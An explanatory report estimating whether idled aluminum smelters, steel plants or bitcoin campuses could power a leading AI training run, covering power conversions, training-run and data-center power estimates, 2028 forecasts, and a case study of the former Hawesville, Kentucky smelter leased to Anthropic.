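# Could an idled smelter, steel plant or bitcoin campus power a frontier AI training run?

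## What an idled industrial site has to offer, and how to count it in megawatts

Aluminum smelters, electric-arc steel plants and large bitcoin mines are among the heaviest industrial users of electricity. A modern smelter uses more power than a city the size of Boston, according to the column *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*. These sites have grid connections of tens to hundreds of megawatts. Some of those connections are now idle or changing hands, and AI developers are looking for similar ones. Working out whether such a site could power one of the largest AI training runs is mostly arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong because people use "megawatts" to mean several different things.

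In a training run, a developer sets the parameters of a single model by processing huge quantities of data on many thousands of chips working together. A large run can need months of continuous operation, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an economic analysis of ways to power AI sites.

An aluminum smelter makes the metal by passing a strong direct current through alumina (aluminum oxide) dissolved in molten salt, in vats called pots. A potline is a long row of pots wired in series, so the same current flows through all of them. *From smelters to servers*, Bell's trade-press survey of old American smelter sites, reports that the Intalco smelter in Washington State had 720 pots in three potlines. Owners usually cut output by switching off a whole potline.

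An electric-arc furnace melts scrap steel in batches, using an arc struck between graphite electrodes and the metal. A bitcoin campus is a group of sheds or containers full of specialized computers that earn coins by guessing answers to a numerical puzzle. The computers can stop at short notice without spoiling anything.

A plant is *curtailed* when its owner has stopped or cut production but keeps the option to restart. It is *closed* when production has ended for good, regardless of how much electrical equipment remains. A plant in either state is an *idled site* until a new user takes its power.

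The comparison matters to AI governance as well as to landowners. Anyone checking that developers are keeping to an agreement on large training runs has to know where such runs can happen. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, lists monitoring power use as one option. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the number of AI training sites at a few dozen, with demand ranging from hundreds of megawatts to 10 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts). The number of sites that need watching depends on how many can carry a leading run, and it would grow if any idled smelter could.

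### Power, energy and the size of a connection

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy used by drawing one megawatt for one hour. A plant that draws 450 MW around the clock uses 10,800 MWh a day, or about 3.9 million MWh over the 8,760 hours in a year.

Power usually limits a training run more than total energy does, because it determines how many chips can run at once. A site with half the megawatts could in principle deliver the same energy over twice the time, but few developers would accept waiting twice as long for a model while competitors are training theirs.

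*Connection capacity* is the most power a site can draw, set by the lowest of the limits on its lines, substation and utility agreement. *Average load* is the energy the site used over a period divided by the length of that period. A smelter's average load is close to its peak because electrolysis runs day and night at a nearly constant current. A steel plant's average can be far below its peak because the furnace draws heavy power while it melts, then pauses while the crew empties and refills it. Annual electricity use is therefore a fair guide to a smelter's connection capacity but can badly understate a steel plant's.

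AI data centers fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that they use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, partly because of idle time and maintenance. During a run, individual servers average 70 to 80% of their rated maximum, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. The connection still has to carry the peaks, so the right comparison is between the industrial site's capacity and the data center's capacity.

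Hourly figures also miss fast swings in a training load. Over hours and days the load looks flat, much like a smelter's, but within milliseconds a single server's demand can jump by thousands of watts, and the servers jump together. A substation that fed potlines for decades has enough capacity for this, but the new owner may have to install equipment to smooth the swings. At a former smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, where TeraWulf is building a data center, the supply contract makes the customer pay to fix any disturbance it causes on the utility's system. TeraWulf included the contract in an August 2026 filing.

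### From tonnes of metal to megawatts

Companies often publish a smelter's capacity in tonnes a year and leave out its electrical load. The conversion is short:

**Smelter load in MW = tonnes a year × MWh per tonne ÷ 8,760**

Bell gives roughly 15 to 16 MWh per tonne for Hawesville and for New Madrid, a Missouri smelter that stopped in 2024. At that rate, a smelter producing 250,000 tonnes a year uses 3.75 to 4 million MWh annually. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of about 430 to 460 MW.

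Hawesville is a real plant of almost exactly this size (OKDiario lists it at 252,000 tons a year), and its new supply contract sets a maximum demand of 482 MW. The formula's estimate is 5 to 11% below that maximum, as one would expect, because the formula gives an average load and a connection needs some headroom above the average.

The energy figure may also omit some of the plant's electricity use. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*, the industry's standard statistical series, counts electricity used up to the point where workers tap liquid metal from the pots, including conversion from alternating to direct current and auxiliaries such as pollution control. It excludes casting the metal and making the carbon anodes. If Bell's range follows the same convention, a smelter that does both on site draws somewhat more power than the formula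 gives.

The tonnage also has to be capacity, not last year's output. Many smelters ran for years with a potline switched off before they shut down entirely, so a formula that uses output from those years would miss the idle line's share of the power connection.

### From the substation to the chips

The power that reaches a data center does not all reach its computers. *Gross power* is everything the site draws, cooling and electrical losses included. *IT power* is the part that reaches the computing hardware, and landlords call it critical IT load. The ratio between them is *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, which gives the second conversion:

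**IT power = gross power ÷ PUE**

PUE is usually calculated as an average, dividing a facility's energy use over some period by the energy its computers used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses peak PUE, the facility's power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher because cooling needs the most power on hot summer days. Without better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

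The computing load that a smelter's grid connection can support is its capacity in megawatts divided by the data center's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. Dividing by an annual average, such as Google's 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, would overstate what the connection can support on an August afternoon.

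Suppose that a data center took over the whole load of the 250,000-tonne smelter as its gross power:

| Smelter's energy use | Gross power | IT power at PUE 1.2 | IT power at PUE 1.3 | IT power at PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MWh per tonne | 428 MW | 357 MW | 329 MW | 306 MW |
| 16 MWh per tonne | 457 MW | 381 MW | 351 MW | 326 MW |

The choice of PUE changes the result by about 50 MW, twice as much as the uncertainty in the smelter's efficiency. The middle column is probably the best guess for a converted site. TeraWulf plans about 370 MW of computing capacity on its 482 MW at Hawesville, a ratio of 1.3. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers together have the same ratio, with 15.7 GW of IT power out of 20.4 GW of gross power.

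Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data center in operation in November 2026 had about 1,037 MW of IT power. Comparing a smelter's 457 MW of gross power directly with that IT figure would overstate the smelter's relative capacity by a fifth or more.

Epoch AI infers many of these estimates from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and judges that about 80% are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated to be within 10% of a threshold is therefore effectively at the threshold. IT power also gives only an upper limit on the size of the run a site could host, because an operator may split one data center among many jobs or several customers.

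Epoch AI also converts IT power into computing capacity, which it measures in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance. As each generation of chips becomes more efficient, the same grid connection can support more H100-equivalents.

### Promised megawatts and usable ones

*Approved megawatts* are power that a utility or grid operator has agreed to supply but may not yet be able to deliver. *Energized megawatts* are power that a site can draw today. The gap is widest in Texas, where many of the bitcoin campuses are. According to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, had requests for 445.8 GW of large new loads in its April 2026 report. Projects totaling 321 GW of that had submitted no studies. ERCOT counted 5.9 GW as energized and another 3.2 GW as approved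 but not yet operating.

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (March 2026) reports 9,042 MW of approved load and 3,883 MW of observed consumption. The consumption figure is well below the 5.9 GW that ERCOT classes as energized, probably because the energized category adds up the highest draw each site has ever recorded, while the 3,883 MW adds up each site's peak within one month.

Both methods measure only the power customers have already drawn. They would therefore count almost nothing for an idled smelter with a live substation, although the site might be able to take hundreds of megawatts as soon as someone installed the machines.

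Electricity service also differs in how dependable it is. A customer with *firm* service can count on its power except in a serious emergency. A customer with *interruptible* (or non-firm) service has agreed to let the utility cut its power when the system is short of supply, usually in return for a lower price. FERC (2026), the federal regulator of American electricity transmission, has set out these options for large loads beside power plants in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

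A firm customer of this kind can reserve a fixed number of megawatts, which it pays for whether or not it uses them, and it may not draw more, as JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains. A non-firm customer gets power only when the lines have spare capacity and the system is not at risk. It pays nothing toward generating capacity because PJM does not plan any for it, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. FERC's order also provides for an interim service that is non-firm until the necessary grid upgrades are complete and firm afterwards.

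Real contracts often fall between the two. The Hawesville contract lets the utility cut power to the data center during the grid operator's highest level of emergency, after customers on interruptible rates but before all others.

Bitcoin miners tolerate power interruptions easily and sometimes make money from them. A smelter can withstand a short cut, but after several hours the metal begins to freeze in the pots. A training run can restart from its last saved state, but an interruption delays it and leaves very expensive chips idle. A campus that used interruptible power as a mine may therefore need a contract for more reliable power before it suits an AI developer.

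### What is left after a shutdown

Most of what a buyer wants from an idled smelter is outside the buildings. At Hawesville, TeraWulf gained access to high-voltage lines, an energized substation and a link to the regional transmission network, according to E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*. The data center will draw power through the utility's five existing 161-kilovolt circuits. Kentucky has also approved a water withdrawal no larger than the smelter's old one.

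Bell points to similar advantages at other sites. The Intalco site is still grid-connected and zoned for industry, and water rights were part of the appeal of Rockdale, a former smelter in Texas. A data center can't use the pots except as scrap, and the owner may have cleared them already. Some of these sites also come with a cleanup obligation.

An existing grid connection is valuable because a new one takes so long to get. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), any customer in Texas that wants 75 MW or more at one site must go through a study of how much load the grid can carry and what new equipment it would need. The new owner of an existing connection may still need such a study, particularly if the new load is larger or behaves differently. But the lines are already built, and the utility has supplied the site's previous load through them for years.

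The old power contract is much less likely to survive. New Madrid stopped largely because its owner could not renew its electricity contract on suitable terms, so a buyer there would get the transmission lines but no power contract. An owner can also keep owing money under a contract after the plant stops. Alcoa fully curtailed its Wenatchee smelter in Washington State in 2015, and in 2018 it paid $62.4 million under the plant's electricity supply agreement.

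The utility's spare generation may also be gone, because once a smelter stops, its supplier has good reason to sell the freed output elsewhere or retire the plants that produced it. At Hawesville, TeraWulf needed a new agreement to replace the smelter's 2013 contract, and none of the local utility's own generation will serve the data center. The utility will instead buy energy and capacity on the regional market, and TeraWulf will bear the full cost and all the price risk.

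## How much power a leading training run draws

AI developers do not publish how much power their training runs use. xAI disclosed how many chips it used for some of its models, so outsiders could estimate the power fairly accurately. For the largest runs of 2026, outsiders are also guessing the number of chips.

An idled site is still worth comparing with three figures: the power of the largest single run of 2026, the capacity of the largest AI data center now operating, and the forecast for the largest run of 2028. The 2026 run matters most, but its power is the least certain of the three.

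### From computing to megawatts

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, now takes 10²⁶ FLOP or more. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that many would take about 400 million years, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

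A run's power follows from its size:

**IT power = training FLOP ÷ (duration in seconds × useful FLOP per second per watt)**

The last term depends on the chips and on how well the developer uses them. A chip's rated speed, in operations per second, is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for more precise 16-bit ones. A training run achieves only 30 to 40% of the rated speed, a share called its *utilization*, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and they keep drawing power while they wait.

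A training run needs power for more than its chips. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 W, but a server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. EPRI puts the figure for a large cluster at around 1,500 W per chip.

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, provides a test of the formula. EPRI estimates that xAI used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s, over perhaps 120 days. That is 10.4 million seconds, so the cluster had to deliver 3.9 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second. An H100 can theoretically do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 400 trillion at 40% utilization. The run therefore needed about 97,000 chips, which would draw 146 MW at 1,500 W each. EPRI estimates that xAI's Memphis data center, Colossus 1, had a peak capacity of about 150 MW at the time.

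The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever estimated the FLOP probably started from the number of chips. It does show that the terms in the formula are about the right size. It is also unclear what the 150 MW covers. EPRI's power figures are gross, but Epoch AI has since estimated the IT power of the same 100,000 chips at 139 MW, which would leave very little for cooling. The Grok 3 figure is therefore uncertain by at least 10 or 20%, and few leading runs are as well documented.

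### How much computing fits in a megawatt

Chips differ so much in efficiency that megawatts alone are a poor guide to what a site can train. Dividing a site's H100-equivalents by its IT power gives a rough measure of its chips' efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The table combines power estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026 with computing estimates it published in June.

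| Site | Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | August 2024 | 237 MW | 80,000 | 340 |
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 720 |
| Stargate Abilene | December 2025 | 211 MW | 250,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | March 2026 | 910 MW | 690,000 | 760 |
| Colossus 2 | mid-2026 | 946 MW | 1,100,000 | 1,160 |

Google mostly runs its own chips, and Colossus 1 began with Nvidia H100s. New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, started with Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, has Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and gets over 50% more computing per megawatt than New Carlisle.

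These ratios are less certain than they look in the table. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates computing capacity by multiplying power by the efficiency of the chips the owner most likely bought, so the ratio mainly reflects its assumption about the chips. The two Colossus sites are better evidence because xAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips there.

A 250,000-tonne smelter could support 330 MW of IT power, enough for about 380,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power. Colossus 1, the record-holder in September 2024, had 100,000, though the largest training runs have grown since then.

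### The largest run of 2026

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI had released that model in July 2025. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the highest power draw of any run in Epoch AI's database, and in August 2026 the record was somewhat over 100 MW. Runs that drew more power may be missing, because the database can include a power estimate only where someone has disclosed enough about the hardware, and most leading developers no longer do.

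The most explicit public estimate of training compute for newer models is in a comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter considers about 10²⁷ FLOP reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud, and calculates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a worked example.

Each company had about 1 to 2 GW of computing in late 2025, and the commenter's example assumes that 300 MW of it went to one run. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium 2 chips, with a combined 8-bit speed of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Three months at 40% utilization then gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Putting this number back into the formula with the same chips just returns the assumed 300 MW, so it can't show how much power the run drew.

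What the formula can do is show how much the answer depends on the hardware. Suppose that a developer did the same 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days on GB200 racks, a Blackwell system with 72 chips per rack. The steps are:

- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs 1.5 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second.
- At 40% utilization, the chips need a rated speed of 3.76 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- A rack has a rated 8-bit speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the run needs about 1,045 racks.
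- At 140 kW per rack, the racks draw 146 MW.

At 16-bit precision each rack is half as fast, so the run needs 293 MW. The 140 kW figure may be slightly low because a whole cluster also has networking equipment outside the racks. The other rows below use the site ratios from the previous table instead.

| Hardware | IT power at 8-bit precision | IT power at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks at 140 kW | 146 MW | 293 MW |
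| Blackwell chips, as at Abilene | 160 MW | 321 MW |
| Trainium 2, as at New Carlisle | 251 MW | 501 MW |
| H100s, as at Colossus 1 | 264 MW | 528 MW |

The table's figures are all for peak IT power. The same amount of computing could take from about 150 to 530 MW. The 8-bit column is probably closer to the truth. In 2025 EPRI wrote that developers had trained most recent models in 16-bit precision but would likely switch to 8-bit soon, and the LessWrong commenter thinks that 8-bit is now the norm for the main phase of training. If utilization were 30% instead of 40%, every figure would be a third higher.

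The FLOP figure could also be too low. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, Grok 4's total would grow to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, which is nearly double the commenter's number and would nearly double the megawatts. But individual models don't follow the trend closely. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP in its main training phase to keep up with the growth between GPT models, and OpenAI trained it with less.

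Another estimate extends the trend in power rather than starting from the chips. EPRI put the largest runs at 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and found that their power had grown 2.2-fold a year. If that rate held for the 17 months from July 2025 to December 2026, peak gross power would roughly triple, to between 300 and 460 MW. Dividing by a PUE of 1.3 gives 235 to 350 MW of IT power, which overlaps with the upper part of the 8-bit estimates.

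Data center capacity also limits a run's power. Models released by mid-2026 were probably in training around the turn of the year. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center had 398 MW of IT power until late December 2025 and 626 MW after that. A run at one site could not have drawn more than that, and would have drawn that much only if the developer gave it the entire site.

A reasonable yardstick for a current leading run is therefore 300 MW of IT power, with a plausible range of 150 to 500 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, 300 MW of IT power needs a connection of about 390 MW. The average IT draw during the run would be lower, perhaps 210 to 240 MW, or 70 to 80% of the servers' rated maximum.

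The yardstick is more likely to be too low than too high, because the largest sites have grown by more than half since the start of 2026. A developer that started a run at one of them this autumn could be using well over 300 MW without anyone outside the company knowing.

It also applies only to the largest runs, and a capable model can need much less power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 3 MW, and the model matched or beat Meta's much more compute-intensive Llama 3 405B on benchmarks, according to EPRI. Nearly any idled smelter or steel plant could host a run like that.

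### Trading time for power

A developer with only 150 MW of IT power could complete the 300 MW run in 200 days instead of 100, but developers have rarely extended runs this way. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Meta trained Llama 3 405B for about 90 days. The longest disclosed run EPRI found among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

Competition is part of the reason, since leading developers release new models every few months. But even a developer with no rivals would face a limit.

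A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits the developer to older chips and training methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of *G* each year, the effective computing from a run of *d* years is proportional to *d* ÷ *G*ᵈ, which is largest when *d* = 1 ÷ ln *G*.

Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. Multiplying these gives *G* = 4.05, and 1 ÷ ln 4.05 is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest run worth doing, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. An earlier version of the analysis put the limit at 14 to 15 months in 2022.

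By the same expression, a run that stops well short of the limit, at 100 days, gets about 71% of the effective computing of the 8.6-month run in 38% of the time. Few developers would therefore wait another five months for the remaining 29% or so.

The limit on run length sets a minimum size for an idled site. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months cuts the power it needs by a factor of 2.6, so the 300 MW run would need about 115 MW of IT power. With less than that, a developer would do better to wait for newer chips. A site with between 115 and 300 MW could complete the run, but it would take more than 100 days, and a developer with a larger site available would presumably use that instead.

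Developers also have less room left to lengthen training runs. Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to either use more chips at once, which takes more power, or accept slower growth in compute.

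### The largest data centers in operation

Data center capacity is much better known than the power draw of training runs, because the buildings are visible in satellite images. New Carlisle tops Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 MW of IT power and Abilene about 824 MW. The *largest-site yardstick* is therefore about 1,000 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

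When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power from the power of their servers, which it considers more reliable than working back from the cooling equipment. With an error factor of 1.4, New Carlisle could have from 740 to 1,450 MW. The order of the top three sites is therefore uncertain, but each is almost certainly larger than any single run that the previous estimates support. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity because its chips are more efficient, and Epoch AI calls it the world's largest on its *AI data centers* page.

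A run could draw far less power than the ceiling these figures set. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all use Colossus 2. Even a developer with a site to itself has many uses for the chips. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

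By December 2025, the largest site could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A company may also build more capacity than it needs for training so that it can decide later how to use it. Amazon could use its Indiana campus for one enormous run, but EPRI notes that it may use the site for smaller models and customer requests if runs of that size turn out to be unnecessary.

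Still, the ceiling has a precedent. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s for Grok 3, as many as Colossus 1 had in September 2024, when it held the record for computing capacity. The 300 MW estimate for 2026 is under a third of the power capacity of today's largest sites. If a developer used as many chips for one run as one of these sites holds, as xAI did in 2024, the largest run would more than triple in size without any new construction.

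The record for IT power at a single site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI calculates from the series of records that it doubled about every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity grew faster, doubling every seven months, because chips also improved. That rate is less certain. When Epoch AI reran the analysis with random errors in the data, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, with a central estimate of 3.3-fold.

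### The forecast for 2028 and beyond

In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest single training run would need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. These are again peak gross figures. The forecast rests on a simple relationship between growth rates:

**Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)**

EPRI assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. Runs would get 10 to 20% longer each year, well below the earlier rate, and hardware would become 33 to 52% more efficient each year. The higher efficiency figure includes a one-time doubling, spread over five years, from the move to 8-bit precision. The middle values give power growth of 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6-fold a year. The forecasters also drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got the same central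 value, with 80% of the results between 2.2 and 2.9.

The projection starts from a trend line value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Growth of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year would raise that to 0.85–1.95 GW at the start of 2028 and 4.1–16.4 GW at the start of 2030, which matches the published ranges.

The forecast depends heavily on its assumption about how long runs last. It assumes that if runs stop getting longer, developers will compensate with bigger clusters, which is why it mostly shows faster growth than in the past. EPRI acknowledges that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, and for that case it offers the historical 2.2-fold rate as a more conservative path, which leads to the bottom of the range. EPRI did not model whether utilities could supply the power, and it expected compute growth to slow at some point, almost certainly by the 2030s.

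The forecast can now be checked against more than a year of evidence. Its growth rates imply that the largest run at the end of 2026 will draw about 390 to 670 MW gross, or 300 to 520 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.3. The 300 MW yardstick for a current run is at the very bottom of the IT power range. Either the largest runs are growing at about the historical rate, or developers are training on a larger scale than outsiders have guessed. An early switch to 8-bit training would also have held power down, but a developer can make that switch only once.

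Construction has kept closer to the plans than one might have expected. EPRI's list of planned sites had Abilene at 1.2 GW in 2026. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power in November works out to 1.0–1.15 GW gross, depending on the cooling. Meta was aiming for 1.5 GW at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI projects 1,676 MW of IT power there at the start of 2028. Epoch AI also projects 2,263 MW at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in May 2028, which would be a record.

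Even these large projects would not keep up the recent pace of growth. Doubling every ten months from 946 MW in June 2026 would give about 4,700 MW by May 2028, twice what Fairwater is due to have. Projects not yet under construction could fill some of the gap, since Epoch AI does not include them. But developers need up to two years to build a site of this kind, so there is little time left to start and finish another by May 2028.

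The *2028 yardstick* is therefore 1 to 2 GW gross, or about 770 to 1,540 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.3. Hyperion alone could host a run at the top of that range if both are on schedule. The 250,000-tonne smelter could supply 330 MW of IT power, between a fifth and two-fifths of what the run needs.

Stretching the run would help the smelter less in 2028 than it does now. If a typical run lasts 100 days in 2025 and gets 15% longer each year, it will last about 150 days by 2028. Extending it to 8.6 months would cut the IT power needed by a factor of only 1.7, to between 450 and 890 MW, still more than the smelter has.

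Even the low end of the forecast for 2030, 4 GW, is more than any site under construction would draw, and well above the roughly 2.7 GW gross that Fairwater would draw at a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI reached a similar figure from a different dataset, in which the power draw of AI supercomputers has doubled every year. On that trend, the largest would need 9 GW in 2030. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW. A developer that wanted a run of that size would probably have to link several sites, and an extra 300 MW in the right place might then be worth having even though it could not host the run alone.

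## Hawesville, Kentucky: a closed smelter leased to Anthropic

The aluminum smelter in Hawesville, a small community on the Ohio River in western Kentucky, stopped in 2022. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has leased the data center being built in its place. Kentucky's utility regulator had to approve the power contract, so the contract and some of the utility's answers to questions about it are public. This makes Hawesville's power supply unusually easy to compare with the 300 MW of IT power that a leading training run probably uses today.

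### The smelter and its 482 MW

The smelter opened in 1969. It used 482 MW continuously and employed more than 600 people, according to TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026). TeraWulf, the Maryland bitcoin miner that now owns the site, has an obvious interest in a high figure.

The plant's tonnage roughly supports the claim. A constant 482 MW works out to 16.8 MWh per ton of capacity, somewhat above Bell's 15 to 16 MWh. Casting metal and making anodes on site could account for the difference, or 482 MW could be the plant's maximum rather than its average, though a data center needs the maximum anyway.

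Century Aluminum kept its Hawesville smelter idle for more than three years. The company then chose Oklahoma for a new smelter, the first in the United States since 1980, and put Hawesville up for sale. In this report's terms, the plant was curtailed from 2022 and closed in 2026.

The grid connection outlasted the smelter because the local utility, Big Rivers Electric Corporation, kept maintaining it. TeraWulf (2026) told regulators that Big Rivers still had about 482 MW of transmission capacity serving the site. The utility had lost about $40 million in transmission charges since the shutdown because nobody was using that capacity, so it had a strong reason to want another customer of the same size there.

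### The sale and the lease

TeraWulf bought the property on February 2, 2026. It paid $200 million in cash and gave Century a 6.8% stake in the subsidiary developing the campus, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. Century's stake does not shrink when the subsidiary raises more money. TeraWulf put the total cost, including the stake's estimated value and transaction costs, at $301.9 million, or about $630,000 per megawatt of connection capacity.

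In return, TeraWulf got more than 250 buildable acres, the lines and the live substation. In May its chief executive, Paul Prager, told investors that the site had "immediate power availability", according to MarketBeat (2026). That was true of the substation, but TeraWulf did not yet have an approved power contract or any buildings for computers.

On July 6 TeraWulf announced that Anthropic had leased about 401 MW of IT power for 20 years, with two five-year renewal options. TeraWulf expects about $19 billion in revenue over the first 20 years, an average of $950 million a year, although rent on each part of the campus starts only when TeraWulf delivers that part.

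Under the lease, the first capacity is due in the second half of 2027 and the full 401 MW by early 2028. In May, before the lease, TeraWulf told regulators that the site would start drawing power in September 2027 and reach its full 482 MW by the end of that year. The lease schedule is slightly later, but both leave little room for delay.

### Who supplies the power, and how firm it is

TeraWulf signed the power contract on March 20, 2026, with Big Rivers and Kenergy, the cooperative that sells electricity in the area. Big Rivers will buy the power through the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the regional grid and its wholesale market.

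It has to buy both capacity and energy there. *Capacity* is a commitment from generators to be available when demand is high, and Big Rivers buys it for a year starting each June. For energy, TeraWulf must forecast the campus's load by 6 a.m. each day for every hour of the following day, and it pays or receives the real-time price for any difference between the forecast and the actual load.

TeraWulf expects a 3% local tax on electricity to raise about $7 million a year at full operation, which implies that it expects to spend about $230 million a year on power. A sample bill attached to the contract assumes that the site runs at 90% of its maximum, or 3.8 million MWh a year. At that usage, the price would be about $60 per MWh, and the electricity would cost about a quarter as much as the average rent.

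The service is firm in that Big Rivers must secure enough capacity to cover the campus's expected peak plus a reserve margin, so MISO's planning takes the load into account. But TeraWulf has lower priority than the utility's other firm customers in a severe grid emergency. Big Rivers can also reduce the load to fix a local voltage problem or comply with an order from MISO.

TeraWulf could also lose power by missing a payment. It has to post collateral worth twice its highest expected monthly bill, not counting capacity, which it must secure separately. If its outstanding bills exceed the collateral, Big Rivers can invoice it daily. Kenergy can then disconnect the campus without further notice if TeraWulf doesn't pay by the next business day. In *Commission Staff's First Request for Information to Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), Kentucky Public Service Commission staff asked whether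 that collateral would have covered the most expensive 48 hours of the previous winter at full load. Very high prices could therefore lead to a disconnection even if the grid keeps working.

TeraWulf must pay transmission charges on the full 482 MW, whether or not it uses that much, once the campus passes 50 MW or the company declares construction complete, whichever comes first. It can reduce that commitment only after six years and with 18 months' notice, and it needs Big Rivers' consent to go above 482 MW. The contract initially lasts 15 years from about when the campus starts up, five years less than the lease, but it renews automatically unless a party gives two years' notice.

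### Regulatory approval

Big Rivers filed the contract on April 14, 2026, as case 2026-00115. The commission suspended it in May for an investigation that could have lasted until October 13. TeraWulf asked for a decision by July 27, arguing that it was unlikely to get affordable financing until it had a final order that nobody could appeal.

Residents had raised concerns about electricity bills and the environment, and the commission held a public meeting in the county in July. Niemeyer (2026) reported in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* that an environmental lawyer had also warned that other customers might end up paying regional transmission costs. The commission nevertheless found that the contract had "adequate protections" for those customers.

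The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) approved the contract on August 21, a little over four months after the filing. Any amendment will also need the commission's approval.

State approval was one of several conditions in the contract. MISO and the Rural Utilities Service, a federal agency that lends to rural cooperatives, must also approve it unless all the parties waive that requirement. Century must transfer its transmission rights, or Big Rivers must obtain equivalent ones. Any party can withdraw if the conditions are still unmet in September 2027, 18 months after signing. TeraWulf has told regulators that the site will begin to draw power in that same month.

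### What was already there, and what TeraWulf has to build

The contract separates old equipment from new at the point where Big Rivers' five 161-kilovolt circuits meet TeraWulf's equipment. It treats the existing facilities on the utility's side as sufficient to deliver the full 482 MW. The circuits also provide some redundancy. If one failed, the other four would need to carry an average of about 120 MW each.

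The cost of any upgrades on the utility's side is uncertain. Big Rivers told the state's attorney general that its own financial risk would be minimal, because the lines are already there and TeraWulf would pay for any additions. In its energy plan, TeraWulf promises to cover all necessary upgrades but doesn't estimate their cost.

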